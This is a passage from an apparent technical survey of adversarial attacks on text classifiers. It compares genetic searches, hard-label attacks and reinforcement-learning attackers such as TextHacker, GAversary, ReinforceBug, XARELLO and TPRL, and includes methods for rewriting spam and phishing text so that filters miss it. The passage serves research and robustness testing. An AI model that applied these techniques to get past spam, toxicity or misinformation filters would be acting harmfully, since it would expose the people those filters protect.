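This makes a text half as likely to mutate as the original once a quarter of its words have been changed, and prevents it from mutating at all once half have been changed. Alzantot's algorithm mutates every child regardless of how much has already changed.

Zang and colleagues also replaced the source of candidates, with words that share the same sememes in HowNet. The table gives success rates on BERT with two sources:

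| Candidates | Search | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | Greedy | 73.0% | 64.6% | 52.7% |
| WordNet | Genetic | 92.9% | 78.4% | 56.0% |
| WordNet | Swarm | 96.2% | 80.9% | 62.6% |
| HowNet | Greedy | 80.5% | 74.8% | 66.3% |
| HowNet | Swarm | 98.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |

The paper also has a row for genetic search with HowNet candidates, but its six figures are identical to those for the swarm with embedding candidates. At least one of the two rows is probably a misprint, so the WordNet rows are the safest basis for comparing the swarm with the genetic algorithm. With WordNet candidates, the swarm beat the genetic algorithm on all three datasets, on both BERT and an LSTM, by 2.5 to 10.4 points. The genetic algorithm beat the greedy attack by a wide margin on BERT, but on the LSTM the greedy attack was level with it on SST-2 and six points ahead on SNLI.

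Much of the remaining gain comes from having more words to choose from. HowNet supplied 11 to 14 substitutes per word and WordNet about three. For "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish", WordNet had none, while HowNet offered cheese, popcorn, ham, chocolate and dozens of others. Zang and colleagues consider many of these appropriate, but although they are all foods, replacing "pie" with "ham" changes the meaning of the sentence.

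The swarm's advantage is also expensive. When Yoo and colleagues ran it in the same search spaces as the other methods, it needed 6.3 times as many queries as the eight-text beam search, for a success rate that was 1.2 points higher on average. (That ratio leaves out one extreme case, which would raise it to 10.8.)

### Starting from a wrong answer

A victim that returns only labels gives a genetic algorithm nothing to rank. Most members of the first generation would still get the correct label and so have the same fitness. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, solve this by running the search in the opposite direction. They start with a heavily edited text that already fools the victim and evolve it back towards the original:

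$$\max_{x^*}\ \text{Sim}(x, x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x^*) \neq f(x).$$

The victim model's label now only determines whether a text is admissible. Fitness is the text's similarity to the original, which the attacker can compute without querying the victim model.

The attack has three stages. It first replaces up to 30% of the text, swapping random words for random embedding neighbours of the same part of speech and stopping when the label changes. It then restores original words one by one, starting with those that improve similarity the most, until one more restoration would bring back the correct label. Finally, the genetic search works on the remaining replacements, with a population of 30 and at most 100 rounds. Mutation first tries restoring a replaced word to the original. If that brings back the correct label, it tries all the word's neighbours and keeps the one with the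 highest similarity that the victim model still misclassifies. Crossover mixes two parents word by word, as in the original algorithm, and the attack discards children that the victim model classifies correctly.

On IMDB, this hard-label attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.0% to 1.1% and changed 3.1% of the words. TextFooler reduced accuracy to 13.6% and changed 6.1% of the words, even though it uses the model's output probabilities. One reason is that TextFooler stops at its first success, while the hard-label attack starts from a success and uses its remaining queries to improve it. The hard-label attack also has no minimum similarity requirement, so it may keep texts that TextFooler would have to reject.

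Without restoration or the genetic search, the attack changed 20.1% of the words in IMDB reviews. Restoration alone lowered this to 6.0%, the genetic search alone to 4.2%, and the two together to 3.1%. Restoration is a plain loop, and it reverses most of the changes that the genetic search would otherwise have to remove. Without it, the search also took at least five times as long.

In *TextHacker*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) keep this plan and add a memory of which words matter. They point out that one replacement in an untouched text seldom changes the label, so a label-only attacker learns little from it. In a text that already fools the victim model, changing one word back often restores the correct label, and each such flip shows which words matter. TextHacker stores this information in a table of weights, one for every candidate at every position. If a swap leaves the victim fooled,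 the new word gains 0.5 and the old one loses 1, so the position as a whole loses importance. If the swap restores the correct label, the signs reverse.

The rest of the search combines local search with recombination. The population has only four texts, and each in turn gets up to eight local moves. Each move picks up to five changed words, preferring unimportant positions, and restores the original words or tries other candidates. Recombination then mixes pairs of texts, using the weights to choose which parent supplies each word. Fitness is the share of words left unchanged, or zero if the text no longer fools the victim model.

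With a limit of 2,000 queries per IMDB review, TextHacker succeeded against BERT on 81.5% of reviews and changed 3.4% of the words, while the attack of Maheshwary and colleagues succeeded on 77.0% and changed 4.8%. Removing the weights lowered TextHacker's success rate by less than two points but raised the share of changed words to 6.2%, so the weights mainly reduce the number of words changed. Replacing the weighted recombination with ordinary crossover made almost no difference, with 81.3% success and 3.7% of words changed.

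Yu and colleagues also tested attacks on a commercial sentiment service from Amazon, using 20 reviews. TextHacker succeeded on 75% of them and two other hard-label attacks on 65% each, a difference of two reviews. The trial shows that such attacks can work on a commercial service, but it provides almost no evidence about which is best.

### GAversary

Singh and colleagues returned to score-based genetic search in June 2026 with an attack called GAversary. It stores each member of the population as a list of edits instead of a full text. If the original is "green grapes are very tasty", the list (2, "apples"), (4, "highly") represents "green apples are highly tasty". This saves memory and simplifies crossover. Each edit from either parent has a 50% chance of passing to the child, and if both parents changed the same word, the child gets one of the two versions. The first generation has up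 to five edits per member, compared with one in Alzantot's algorithm.

Fitness is the gap between the victim model's raw scores for the right and wrong classes, which the search tries to close. The description mentions only two classes, although one of the datasets has four. Parents with better fitness are more likely to be selected, and their children replace the whole population. The description includes no rule for keeping the best member.

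The main novelty is in the mutation. Alzantot's Perturb looks up neighbours of the word to be replaced. GAversary hides that word, takes up to four words on each side, estimates which point in the embedding space would fit the gap, and uses the words nearest to that point as candidates. It then picks the one that moves the victim model's prediction furthest towards the wrong class. Singh and colleagues don't explain how they compute the estimate, and the embedding they use has no built-in way to predict a missing word. Their examples include "mister" for "mr" and "ultimate" for "final", which look more like neighbours of the hidden word than predictions from its context. One example even changes "the" to "per", though the method is supposed to leave such words unchanged.

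They compared GAversary with BAE and with A2T, a fast attack that ranks words by the victim model's gradients and takes candidate replacements from a counter-fitted embedding. The table gives the victims' accuracy and the share of words changed by the two black-box attacks, GAversary and BAE. WordCNN and WordLSTM are small networks that predate BERT.

| Data and victim | No attack | GAversary | BAE | A2T | Words changed: GAversary | BAE |
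|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, WordCNN | 76.8% | 5.8% | 27.6% | 44.3% | 21.4% | 12.9% |
| Film reviews, WordLSTM | 77.9% | 7.0% | 25.0% | 38.6% | 20.4% | 11.8% |
| Film reviews, BERT | 84.2% | 19.5% | 36.5% | 59.8% | 20.7% | 13.7% |
| AG-News, WordCNN | 91.6% | 56.9% | 73.9% | 82.2% | 13.1% | 6.7% |
| AG-News, WordLSTM | 91.6% | 62.1% | 73.5% | 77.5% | 12.7% | 6.7% |
| AG-News, BERT | 95.1% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 82.9% | 12.3% | 7.3% |

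GAversary reduced accuracy the most in every row, partly because it has no filters, and it changed 1.5 to 2 times as many words as BAE. Its texts scored only slightly lower on similarity to the originals, as measured by a sentence encoder (0.84 for BERT on film reviews, against 0.85 for BAE and 0.87 for A2T), but changing a few words barely affects that score.

The results on AG-News, a set of news items in four topics, are much weaker. BERT still classified 73.2% of the items correctly, so about three quarters of the attacks failed. The dataset doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Maheshwary and colleagues reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on AG-News to 5.8% using only the classifier's predicted labels, and they changed 12.2% of the words, almost exactly the same share as GAversary. Their search was longer and could use up to 50 candidates per word, so GAversary may have stopped too soon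 or had too few good candidates.

It is unclear how long GAversary searched, because the paper gives two conflicting sets of settings and neither fits the reported number of queries. The text gives a population of 60 and reports no improvement after 20 generations, while the settings table lists a population of 20 and a maximum of 30 generations. On AG-News, a failed attack with the smaller population would have to score about 600 texts over 30 generations, not counting the candidates it tries during mutation. If 77% of the attacks on BERT ran to the end and failed, the average would be at least 460 queries, but Singh and colleagues report 218. Either many failed runs ended early or the count leaves out some queries.

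The abstract's figure for run time also needs context. The increase of about 5% is relative to BAE with BERT as the victim, where GAversary took 1,547 seconds and BAE took 1,484. A2T took 400 seconds on the same texts. Against the two smaller victims, GAversary was the fastest of the three. Singh and colleagues seem right to recommend GAversary for offline tests of a classifier, where the tester wants to find as many weaknesses as possible and can accept unrealistic texts.

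### Where genetic searches fail

A genetic search can do little with short texts. The hypotheses in SNLI average nine words, so a limit of 25% allows two changes. In Alzantot's algorithm, each member of the first generation has one change. Crossover may combine two changes, and the mutation that follows adds a third, which breaks the limit unless crossover has dropped an edit. The search is therefore nearly over after one round. Repeated Perturb never succeeded under this limit. More searching doesn't help if the permitted texts include no adversarial example. In one of the spaces that Yoo and colleagues tested on film-review sentences, the genetic algorithm, the swarm and the eight-text beam search all reached the same success rate, 21.8%. They had probably succeeded on nearly every sentence that had an adversarial example in that space. The genetic algorithm used 516 queries per success,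 compared with 175 for the beam search.

Long texts bring the opposite problem, premature convergence. The fittest members have the most children, so after some generations the population may consist of close relatives that share the same edits. Crossover then produces more near-copies, and the search gets stuck on a text that no single mutation improves. Maheshwary and colleagues report that their genetic search got stuck in most cases when they started it from the heavily edited text without first restoring any words. The usual remedies keep the population varied. The swarm method delays convergence, NSGA-II favours texts whose scores differ from those of their neighbours, and the quality-diversity methods described in the 2026 survey keep separate archives for different kinds of solution. Weaker selection also helps. Maheshwary and colleagues make a parent's chance of being drawn proportional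 to $e^z$, where $z$ is its similarity to the original, so a text with similarity 0.9 is only 1.35 times as likely to be drawn as one with 0.6.

Keeping more members costs queries, and when queries are limited the size of the population can decide the result. Yu and colleagues ran four attacks on IMDB reviews with BERT as the victim, a limit of 2,000 queries and two population sizes:

| Attack | Success, 4 members | Success, 30 members | Words changed, 4 members | Words changed, 30 members |
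|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot's genetic attack | 88.2% | 35.5% | 9.4% | 3.4% |
| Particle swarm | 75.6% | 47.3% | 6.4% | 2.8% |
| Hard-label genetic attack | 65.3% | 77.0% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| TextHacker | 81.5% | 80.6% | 3.4% | 4.7% |

With a population of 30, the original genetic attack runs out of queries after a few generations and fails on most reviews. A population of four gives it the highest success rate in the table, ahead of TextHacker, but it changes almost three times as many words. In their main comparison, Yu and colleagues report a success rate of 50.9% for the genetic attack, with 5.0% of the words changed. They say they adjusted its population size to improve its performance, so they presumably also wanted to keep the number of changes low. A smaller population does well with 2,000 queries under the stated limit of 25% changed words, which a reader could not tell from the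 50.9% alone.

The last weakness is that fitness usually ignores fluency. Alzantot's algorithm uses a language model only when it inserts a word, to check how the word fits with those around it at that moment. Crossover can later place the word next to an edit from the other parent, and the algorithm doesn't check the new combination. GAversary has no separate check on the finished wording. Mathai and colleagues measure perplexity over the whole text, but only when they choose a winner from the final population. They divide the product of the two similarity scores by the perplexity loss raised to the power 1.2 and take the text with the highest result. By then, the search may already have discarded the most fluent candidates. An attacker could make fluency a fourth objective from the start. This would take more computing time but no additional queries, because the attacker can run the language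 model on their own machine.

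## Training a reinforcement-learning attacker

A reinforcement-learning attacker trains a single policy on thousands of texts. Edits that work change the policy's parameters, so what the attacker learns from one text carries over to the next. A genetic search that finds that replacing "great" with "terrific" lowers a classifier's confidence in one review has to rediscover this in the next.

### The attack as a series of decisions

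Published attacks define the states, actions and rewards in two main ways.

An editing attack treats the current text as the state and a single replacement as the action. If the text has 512 positions with 20 candidates each, the policy chooses among 10,240 actions. After each edit, the attacker submits the new text to the victim model, and the reward is the drop in the model's probability for the correct class since the previous step. If that probability goes from 0.90 to 0.75 and then to 0.40, the rewards are 0.15 and 0.35, which add up to the total drop of 0.50. The episode ends when the label changes or the policy reaches its step limit.

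A rewriting attack produces a new text one word at a time. The state is the original text plus the words written so far, and the action is the next word. A classifier's output on half a sentence is of little use, so the reward comes only after the last word. Training takes many samples because it is hard to tell from a single reward which of perhaps 30 words made the difference.

### The policy gradient

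Write $\pi_\theta(x^*|x)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ turns the original $x$ into $x^*$, and $r(x^*,x)$ for the reward. The expected reward for this text is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{x^*} \pi_\theta(x^*|x)\, r(x^*,x).$$

The attacker wants to know how to change $\theta$ so that $J$ rises. The reward depends on the victim and on the two texts but not on $\theta$, so only the probabilities need differentiating:

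$$\nabla J = \sum_{x^*} \nabla \pi_\theta(x^*|x)\, r(x^*,x).$$

This sum runs over every text the policy could produce, which is far too many to compute. But the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, so $\pi \nabla \log \pi$ can take the place of $\nabla \pi$:

$$\nabla J = \sum_{x^*} \pi_\theta(x^*|x)\,\big[\, r(x^*,x)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(x^*|x) \,\big].$$

The right-hand side is now an average over the policy's output, so an attacker can estimate it by sampling. The attacker generates texts with the policy, submits each to the victim, multiplies each text's reward by the gradient of that text's log-probability, and averages the results. This estimate, known as REINFORCE, suits black-box attacks because it doesn't require the victim's gradient.

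The policy-gradient estimate is noisy. Suppose a policy chooses between two edits with rewards of 0.2 and 0.6 and currently picks each half the time. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds of the better edit. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is +0.5 for the better edit and −0.5 for the worse one, and the estimate multiplies this gradient by the reward. Sampling the better edit gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, which makes the better edit more likely. Sampling the worse edit gives 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.10, which makes the worse edit more likely because its reward is positive. The average is +0.10, so the policy improves in the long run, but individual samples can move it in opposite directions.

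The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from each reward, such as the average reward of 0.4. The two samples then give 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and (−0.2) × (−0.5) = 0.10, which both have the correct sign. The baseline doesn't bias the estimate, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ is zero.

Large updates are another danger, since a damaged policy also produces the samples for the next update. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which two of the attacks below use, limits the size of each step. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and $A$ its advantage, meaning how much better it did than expected. PPO maximises the average of

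$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big),$$

where "clip" keeps the ratio within the stated range. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a successful edit that had a probability of 0.10 brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.12, so the update has no reason to push it higher.

### Working out a reward

A reward that counts only the victim's loss of confidence invites the policy to wreck the text. Most attackers therefore add a similarity score. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, combine the two in a weighted average, where $F_y$ is again the victim's probability for the correct class:

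$$r = a\,[F_y(x) - F_y(x^*)] + (1-a)\,\text{Sim}(x, x^*).$$

The weight $a$ decides which edits the policy learns to prefer. Take two invented edits, one mild and one drastic:

| Edit | Confidence drop | Similarity | Reward, a = 0.5 | Reward, a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Edit A scores higher with equal weights, and edit B scores higher at a weight of 0.8. The preference switches at about 0.59, and the mathematics doesn't determine which side of that threshold is right. A multi-objective genetic search can keep both edits and leave the choice until the end, but a single weight must be chosen before training a policy.

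The formula also doesn't account for whether the attack has succeeded. Suppose a third edit lowers the victim's confidence in the correct class from 95% to 65%, with a similarity of 1.00. At equal weights its reward is 0.65, the same as for B, even though B lowers that confidence to 15%. An unedited copy gets a reward of 0.50.

An attacker can instead enforce the constraints as hard limits. *A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2022) gives a text no reward if it breaks any constraint, however well it fools the victim classifier. An attacker who expects a detector can also include the detector's score in the reward.

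### Rewriting the whole text

In *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, Wong (2017) trained a sequence-to-sequence network to rewrite spam so that a filter would accept it. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that relies on how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. It was 96.0% accurate on emails from the energy company Enron, which Wong had shortened to 30 words or symbols each. To measure how similar a rewrite was to the original, Wong trained an autoencoder, a network that turns a message into a list of numbers and reconstructs the message from that list, and compared the lists for the two versions. The rewriter started as a copy of the autoencoder, so at first it mostly reproduced its input.

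The reward was a weighted average of this similarity and the victim filter's probability for "not spam". With equal weights, the attacker changed "now we have more fresh version of program" to "we have have your version of programs". This raised the probability of "not spam" from 0.008% to 0.2%, so the filter still classified the message as spam. With 95% of the weight on fooling the filter, the attacker changed "why pay more? get free life insurance quotes" to "why pay us? get your online insurance quotes", and the probability of "not spam" stayed below one in a trillion.

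The reward is a likely reason for such small gains. At equal weights, raising the probability from 0.008% to 0.2% adds only about 0.001 to the reward, and a slight loss of similarity would cancel that. When the victim model is this confident, the policy therefore gets almost no signal to learn from. Rewarding the change in log-probability would have made the same progress show up clearly in the reward.

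In *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019) built a much more successful rewriter. It works with both words and characters, so it can paraphrase "movie was good" as "film is gud". They first trained it on five million pairs of paraphrases with added misspellings, which taught it to vary a text but not to fool a classifier. Part of the network also learned to imitate the victim classifier's predictions, which gave the rewriter an estimate of which words mattered.

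Reinforcement learning came last. The reward gave a weight of 1 to the victim's loss of confidence, 0.5 to similarity of meaning and 0.25 to similarity of spelling. The baseline was the reward for the network's own most probable rewrite, so training favoured a sampled text only if it beat what the network would have written by default. (The printed formula multiplies this difference by the log-probability of the default text instead of the sampled one. That would reward the default for losing, so it is probably a misprint.)

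The victims were two small convolutional networks. Vijayaraghavan and Roy report relative falls in accuracy, which work out as follows:

| Attack | Accuracy on IMDB | Accuracy on AG-News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 89.1% |
| Random edits | 87.7% | 80.5% |
| Translation into German and back | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Rewriter before reinforcement learning | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| DeepWordBug | 28.1% | 30.5% |
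| Rewriter after reinforcement learning | 18.5% | 24.8% |

The most useful comparison here is between the rewriter before and after reinforcement learning, because the network is the same. Reinforcement learning lowered the victim models' accuracy by another 37 and 34 points. The rewriter's lead over DeepWordBug is less informative, because the paper reports neither the number of queries nor the share of words changed.

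Vijayaraghavan and Roy also showed each of 100 successful examples to three people. The readers' sentiment labels matched the original label 94.6% of the time, so most attacks fooled the classifier without changing the review's sentiment. The average similarity rating was 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3, which suggests that readers noticed a fair amount of change.

### One edit at a time

Rewriters can alter any part of a text, including a phishing link that has to keep working. *ReinforceBug* (Sabir, Babar and Gaire, 2021) avoids this by choosing edits from a fixed list of 14 operations and leaving web addresses unchanged, along with names in some datasets. The operations include replacing a letter with a look-alike, deleting a letter, replacing a word with a synonym, and adding a related word next to the original.

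ReinforceBug uses an unusual state, a list of influential words from a whole collection of texts rather than a single text. For spam, the list includes words such as "click" and "attached". An action picks a word, an operation and a replacement, and applies the change to every text that contains the word and still needs an adversarial version, so the policy learns which changes work across many texts. Each word can change only once per episode.

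A candidate text earns nothing if it has too many spelling or grammar errors or a similarity below 0.60. If it passes but does not yet fool the victim, the reward is the relative fall in the victim's score. Once the text succeeds, the reward also increases with similarity and decreases with errors and the share of words changed. Sabir and colleagues trained the policy with PPO and then ran it on texts it had not seen:

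| Data | TextBugger: success | TextFooler: success | ReinforceBug: success | TextFooler: hours | ReinforceBug: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 42.4% | 21.0% | 31.8% | 51.1 | 32.3 |
| Twitter spam | 64.7% | 12.6% | 12.7% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Yelp reviews | 50.4% | 39.3% | 46.2% | 64.3 | 39.5 |
| Toxic comments | 34.0% | 16.1% | 30.2% | 15.3 | 9.4 |

ReinforceBug beat TextFooler by eight points on average, slightly less than the 10% in the paper's abstract, but there was no real difference on tweets. TextBugger succeeded more often on all four datasets but changed 21% to 39% of the words, compared with 6% to 13% for ReinforceBug. TextBugger also altered almost every web address in the tweets used for training, which would make many of those messages useless to a spammer. The three attacks allowed different edits, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of learning.

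*Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) provides a better test of learning because it evaluates its attack, XARELLO, both with and without training. XARELLO uses BERT to propose 20 candidates for each position and makes one replacement at a time. The reward is 1 if the replacement changes the label, and otherwise equals the shift in the victim's score towards the opposite class.

XARELLO uses Q-learning instead of a policy gradient. It trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well from then on. After each step, training moves the estimate towards

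$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $s'$ is the new text and $\gamma = 0.5$ discounts later rewards. Suppose an edit gains nothing at once but allows the next edit to change the label. Its value is 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is more than an edit that lowers the victim's confidence by 0.3 and leads nowhere. A greedy attack would choose the second edit.

During training, XARELLO goes through the training set 20 times, making five attempts at each text with up to five edits per attempt. At first it picks every action at random, and the share of random actions later falls to 10%. During the attack, it always takes the action with the highest estimated value, for up to 200 steps on short texts and 1,000 on long ones.

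Przybyła and colleagues tested it on four tasks related to misinformation. These are the results against BERT, with average queries per text:

| Task | BERT-Attack | XARELLO, untrained | XARELLO, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 77.0%, 147 queries | 86.2%, 74 | 99.5%, 7 |
| Propaganda | 69.7%, 80 | 76.9%, 90 | 96.2%, 30 |
| Rumours | 43.9%, 774 | 33.3%, 764 | 43.6%, 632 |
| Biased news | 96.5%, 648 | 56.0%, 600 | 58.3%, 564 |

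The figures cover all texts, including any that the victim misclassified before the attack. Training helped greatly on the two tasks with short texts. Success within seven queries on a fact-checking claim means that the policy had usually learned beforehand which few edits to try. The attack also worked on a larger victim, as XARELLO succeeded on 99.5% of the fact-checking texts against Gemma, a language model with two billion parameters.

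Training helped much less on long texts, and BERT-Attack still performed far better on biased news. News articles often fill the whole 512-token window, and five edits rarely change the label of a text that long. The policy therefore seldom receives the reward of 1 during training and has little to learn from. Longer training episodes might fix this but would require more computation.

### Paraphrasing with a pretrained language model

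Wong's rewriter learned English from about 27,000 shortened emails. More recent attackers start with a large pretrained model that already writes fluently. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (Kassem and Saad, 2024) introduces TPRL, an attack built on Google's language model FLAN-T5. Kassem and Saad first trained the model to paraphrase, using about 77,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair had to have similar meanings but different words and word order, so that the model would not learn to copy. They then used PPO to make the paraphrases harder for a particular classifier to label correctly.

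Half of the reward is one minus the victim model's probability for the correct class. The other half is a mutual-implication score. A separate model estimates the probability that the original implies the paraphrase and the probability that the paraphrase implies the original, and the score is their average. Kassem and Saad chose this over ordinary similarity scores because those scores are high for "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop", although neither sentence implies the other.

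The reward also includes a penalty for moving away from the original paraphraser, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence grows as the new policy's next-word probabilities move further from the original's. The penalty helps keep the output in normal English, even where garbled text would confuse the victim more.

On the adversarial test sets, a BERT classifier labeled 34.8% of TPRL's texts correctly, compared with 64.4% of texts from the same paraphraser before reinforcement learning. This comparison is rough because the untrained paraphraser ran on fewer datasets. Style transfer, an attack that rewrites a text in another style, lowered accuracy further, to 30.6%, but often by changing the sentiment. Human readers checked 100 texts and found that 72% of TPRL's examples kept the original label, compared with 32% for style transfer. Only 36 of the 100 texts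 came from TPRL, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 84%.

Kassem and Saad built TPRL to improve classifiers by adding its output to the training data. Accuracy on TPRL's adversarial texts then rose by 3 to 13 points, depending on the classifier. Accuracy on ordinary texts changed little and sometimes fell.

Roth and colleagues also trained a paraphraser, using REINFORCE with a baseline and a KL penalty. Training improved the success rate in every condition they tried on two sentiment datasets. For a fixed amount of computing, the trained model succeeded much more often than attacks that replace single words, and about as often as the most computationally intensive of them. It also produced several adversarial versions of each text, which word-replacement attacks can't easily do. The two-page paper gives no success rates, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

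### A learned source of candidates

RL-ATTACK goes back to replacing single tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and trains far fewer parameters than the paraphrasers do. Chen and colleagues keep BERT's encoder frozen and train only a layer on top of it, which has about 0.6 million of the model's 109.5 million parameters. For each position, this layer assigns a probability to every token in BERT's vocabulary of 30,522.

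During training, the attack picks three positions at random, samples a replacement for each, and submits the result to the victim. A policy-gradient step then raises the probability of replacements that received a high reward. The attack makes all three replacements at once, so there is one decision per text and no sequence of states.

The attack is a ranked greedy search that tries up to 40 of the trained layer's candidates at each of the three most influential positions. Reinforcement learning changes only which candidates the search tries, so RL-ATTACK is similar to BERT-Attack, except that its replacements are tuned to one victim model.

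The attack targeted BERT classifiers for textual entailment and could edit only the hypothesis. MNLI is an entailment dataset with text from several genres, and its matched test set uses the same genres as the training data.

| Attack | SNLI: accuracy after attack | Queries | MNLI matched: accuracy after attack | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 4.0% | 60 | 9.6% | 78 |
| BERT-Attack | 5.7% | 16 | 7.9% | 19 |
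| RL-ATTACK, untrained | 5.7% | 18 | 3.0% | 14 |
| RL-ATTACK, trained | 2.0% | 13 | 0.9% | 15 |

On MNLI's mismatched test set, which covers other genres, training lowered the accuracy from 2.1% to 0.8% and the number of queries from 32 to 16. The main result of about 2% accuracy or less within 20 queries therefore holds, but the untrained attack comes close to it. Most of the drop in the victim's accuracy occurs because BERT's own suggestions include many tokens that cause the classifier to make errors. Training lowers accuracy by another one to four points. The low query counts are also partly due to short texts, since ranking the tokens of a nine-word hypothesis takes about nine queries and leaves only a few for replacements.

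Chen and colleagues set $a = 1$ in all of these experiments, which turns off the similarity half of the reward. Without it, the attack in one example replaced the full stop at the end of the hypothesis "Bin Ladin's agenda stood out among those people." with the letter g. The last word became "peopleg", and the victim model's prediction changed from entailment (92% confidence) to neutral (58%). The edit is tiny, but any spellchecker would flag it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack has no explicit constraint on grammar.

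They also propose two other versions of the confidence term. One passes the drop through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. The other multiplies the drop by the victim's original confidence, so that texts the victim was sure about count for more. The sigmoid shrinks the difference between edits A and B above, turning drops of 0.52 and 0.80 into 0.63 and 0.69. It also gives 0.50 to an edit that leaves the victim's confidence unchanged and 0.45 to one that raises it by 0.2. Because the published training formula subtracts no baseline, training with the sigmoid version pushes up the probability of every sampled edit, and the noise problem from the two-edit example returns.

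The choice of version may not matter much. Chen and colleagues compared the three versions only in separate experiments on chat models, and no version, weight or number of edits was consistently best across the 99 combinations. Their results give no reason to prefer one version for attacks on classifiers.

### Paying once or paying per text

A policy can be cheap to use and very expensive to train. If training takes $T$ queries, each later attack takes $q$, and a search that needs no training takes $g$ per text, the policy saves queries only after

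$$n = \frac{T}{g - q}$$

texts.

XARELLO's settings allow an estimate of how many queries training takes for fact-checking. Each of the 20 rounds covers 3,200 training texts and 400 test texts. Each text takes 5 steps if every attempt succeeds at once, and up to 25 otherwise. At one query per step, training takes between 360,000 and 1.8 million queries, though saving the victim's answers to repeated texts would reduce the number. The trained policy uses about 139 fewer queries per text than BERT-Attack, so it makes up for the training queries after roughly 2,600 to 13,000 texts.

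The policy breaks even sooner against a genetic search. In the tests by Yoo and colleagues, the genetic algorithm used 1,063 queries per success on film reviews in the WordNet search space. If it needed as many here, the policy would break even after 340 to 1,700 texts. The tasks and permitted edits differ, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. A search is still the better choice for attacking a hundred texts. A policy makes sense for a tester who runs thousands of texts through the same classifier, but a major update to the classifier may require retraining.

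Most papers leave training out of their query counts. Przybyła and colleagues rightly argue that a platform is more likely to tolerate 5 similar messages from a user than 133, but the attacker would first have needed hundreds of thousands of queries for training. They do say that their attacker already has some experience with the classifier. Chen and colleagues exclude training queries because their victim models run offline at little cost, which is reasonable for someone testing their own model. Training XARELLO also took 18 to 42 hours on one high-end graphics card.

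An outsider could train against a local copy or a similar model and hope that the resulting examples also fool the target. ReinforceBug's examples fooled other classifiers for the same task 46% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 16% to 72%, so an attacker couldn't rely on them to work against a different model.

### How training goes wrong

Some training runs fail from the start. Kassem and Saad report that for BERT-base on hate speech, the paraphraser found no effective attack and kept earning low rewards. Other runs start well and then get worse. Sabir and colleagues report that Wong's method becomes unstable after a few edits, and they chose PPO partly to avoid large updates. Roth and colleagues stop training once performance on the test set drops below a threshold. These precautions make a single training run weak evidence, and few of these papers show how much results vary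 across random seeds.

A policy can also come to rely on one kind of edit, because training makes successful actions more probable and the policy then explores less. Roth and colleagues show six adversarial versions of a sentence about net sales that "decreased". All six replace this word with "were limited" and otherwise differ in little more than an article or a missing figure. ReinforceBug mainly used two of its 14 operations, synonym replacement and word insertion. One insertion changed "my family" to "my family relatives". A thousand successful examples may therefore reveal only one weakness to a tester. To reduce this repetition, XARELLO lowers the value of any edit it has already tried on the same text.

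The most serious failure is a policy that earns its reward by changing the text's correct label. XARELLO's reward has no term for meaning, and in the propaganda task it learned to remove loaded words. "That type of injustice" became "that type of work", and "vicious comments" became "comments". Loaded language is part of what makes a sentence propaganda, so a classifier may be right to change its answer after such an edit.

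Including a meaning score in the reward reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. TPRL's reward included mutual implication, yet it rewrote a review which said that the film *The Bourne Identity* "proves that a fresh take is always possible" to say that the film proves "you dont need to reinvent the wheel". The new version is still praise, but it makes nearly the opposite point. In one of the net-sales examples from Roth and colleagues, "EUR 59.9 million" became "EUR 59" despite the hard constraints. A genetic search can exploit the same gaps in a similarity score, but it has to find them separately in each text, whereas a policy that finds one during training will keep using it wherever it works.

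## Checking that the meaning has survived

In the earlier example where "a bright sheen" became "a bad sheen", the classifier was right to change its answer, so there was no attack to detect. A tester who counts such a text as adversarial overstates the attack's success. The tester probably also understates the detector's performance, because the text is now an ordinary negative review with little in it to flag. Even if a detector of tampering ought to notice the edit, the operator of a filter loses nothing when the filter classifies the altered text correctly. Testers therefore need to check the labels of altered texts before they can draw much from a detection rate.

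### How readers labelled edited reviews

Alzantot and colleagues tested their genetic attack by asking 20 volunteers to label 100 adversarial film reviews as positive or negative. The labels matched the original sentiment 92.3% of the time. The volunteers also rated how much 100 adversarial reviews differed from the originals, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which they call a small difference, although it is close to the scale's midpoint of 2.5.

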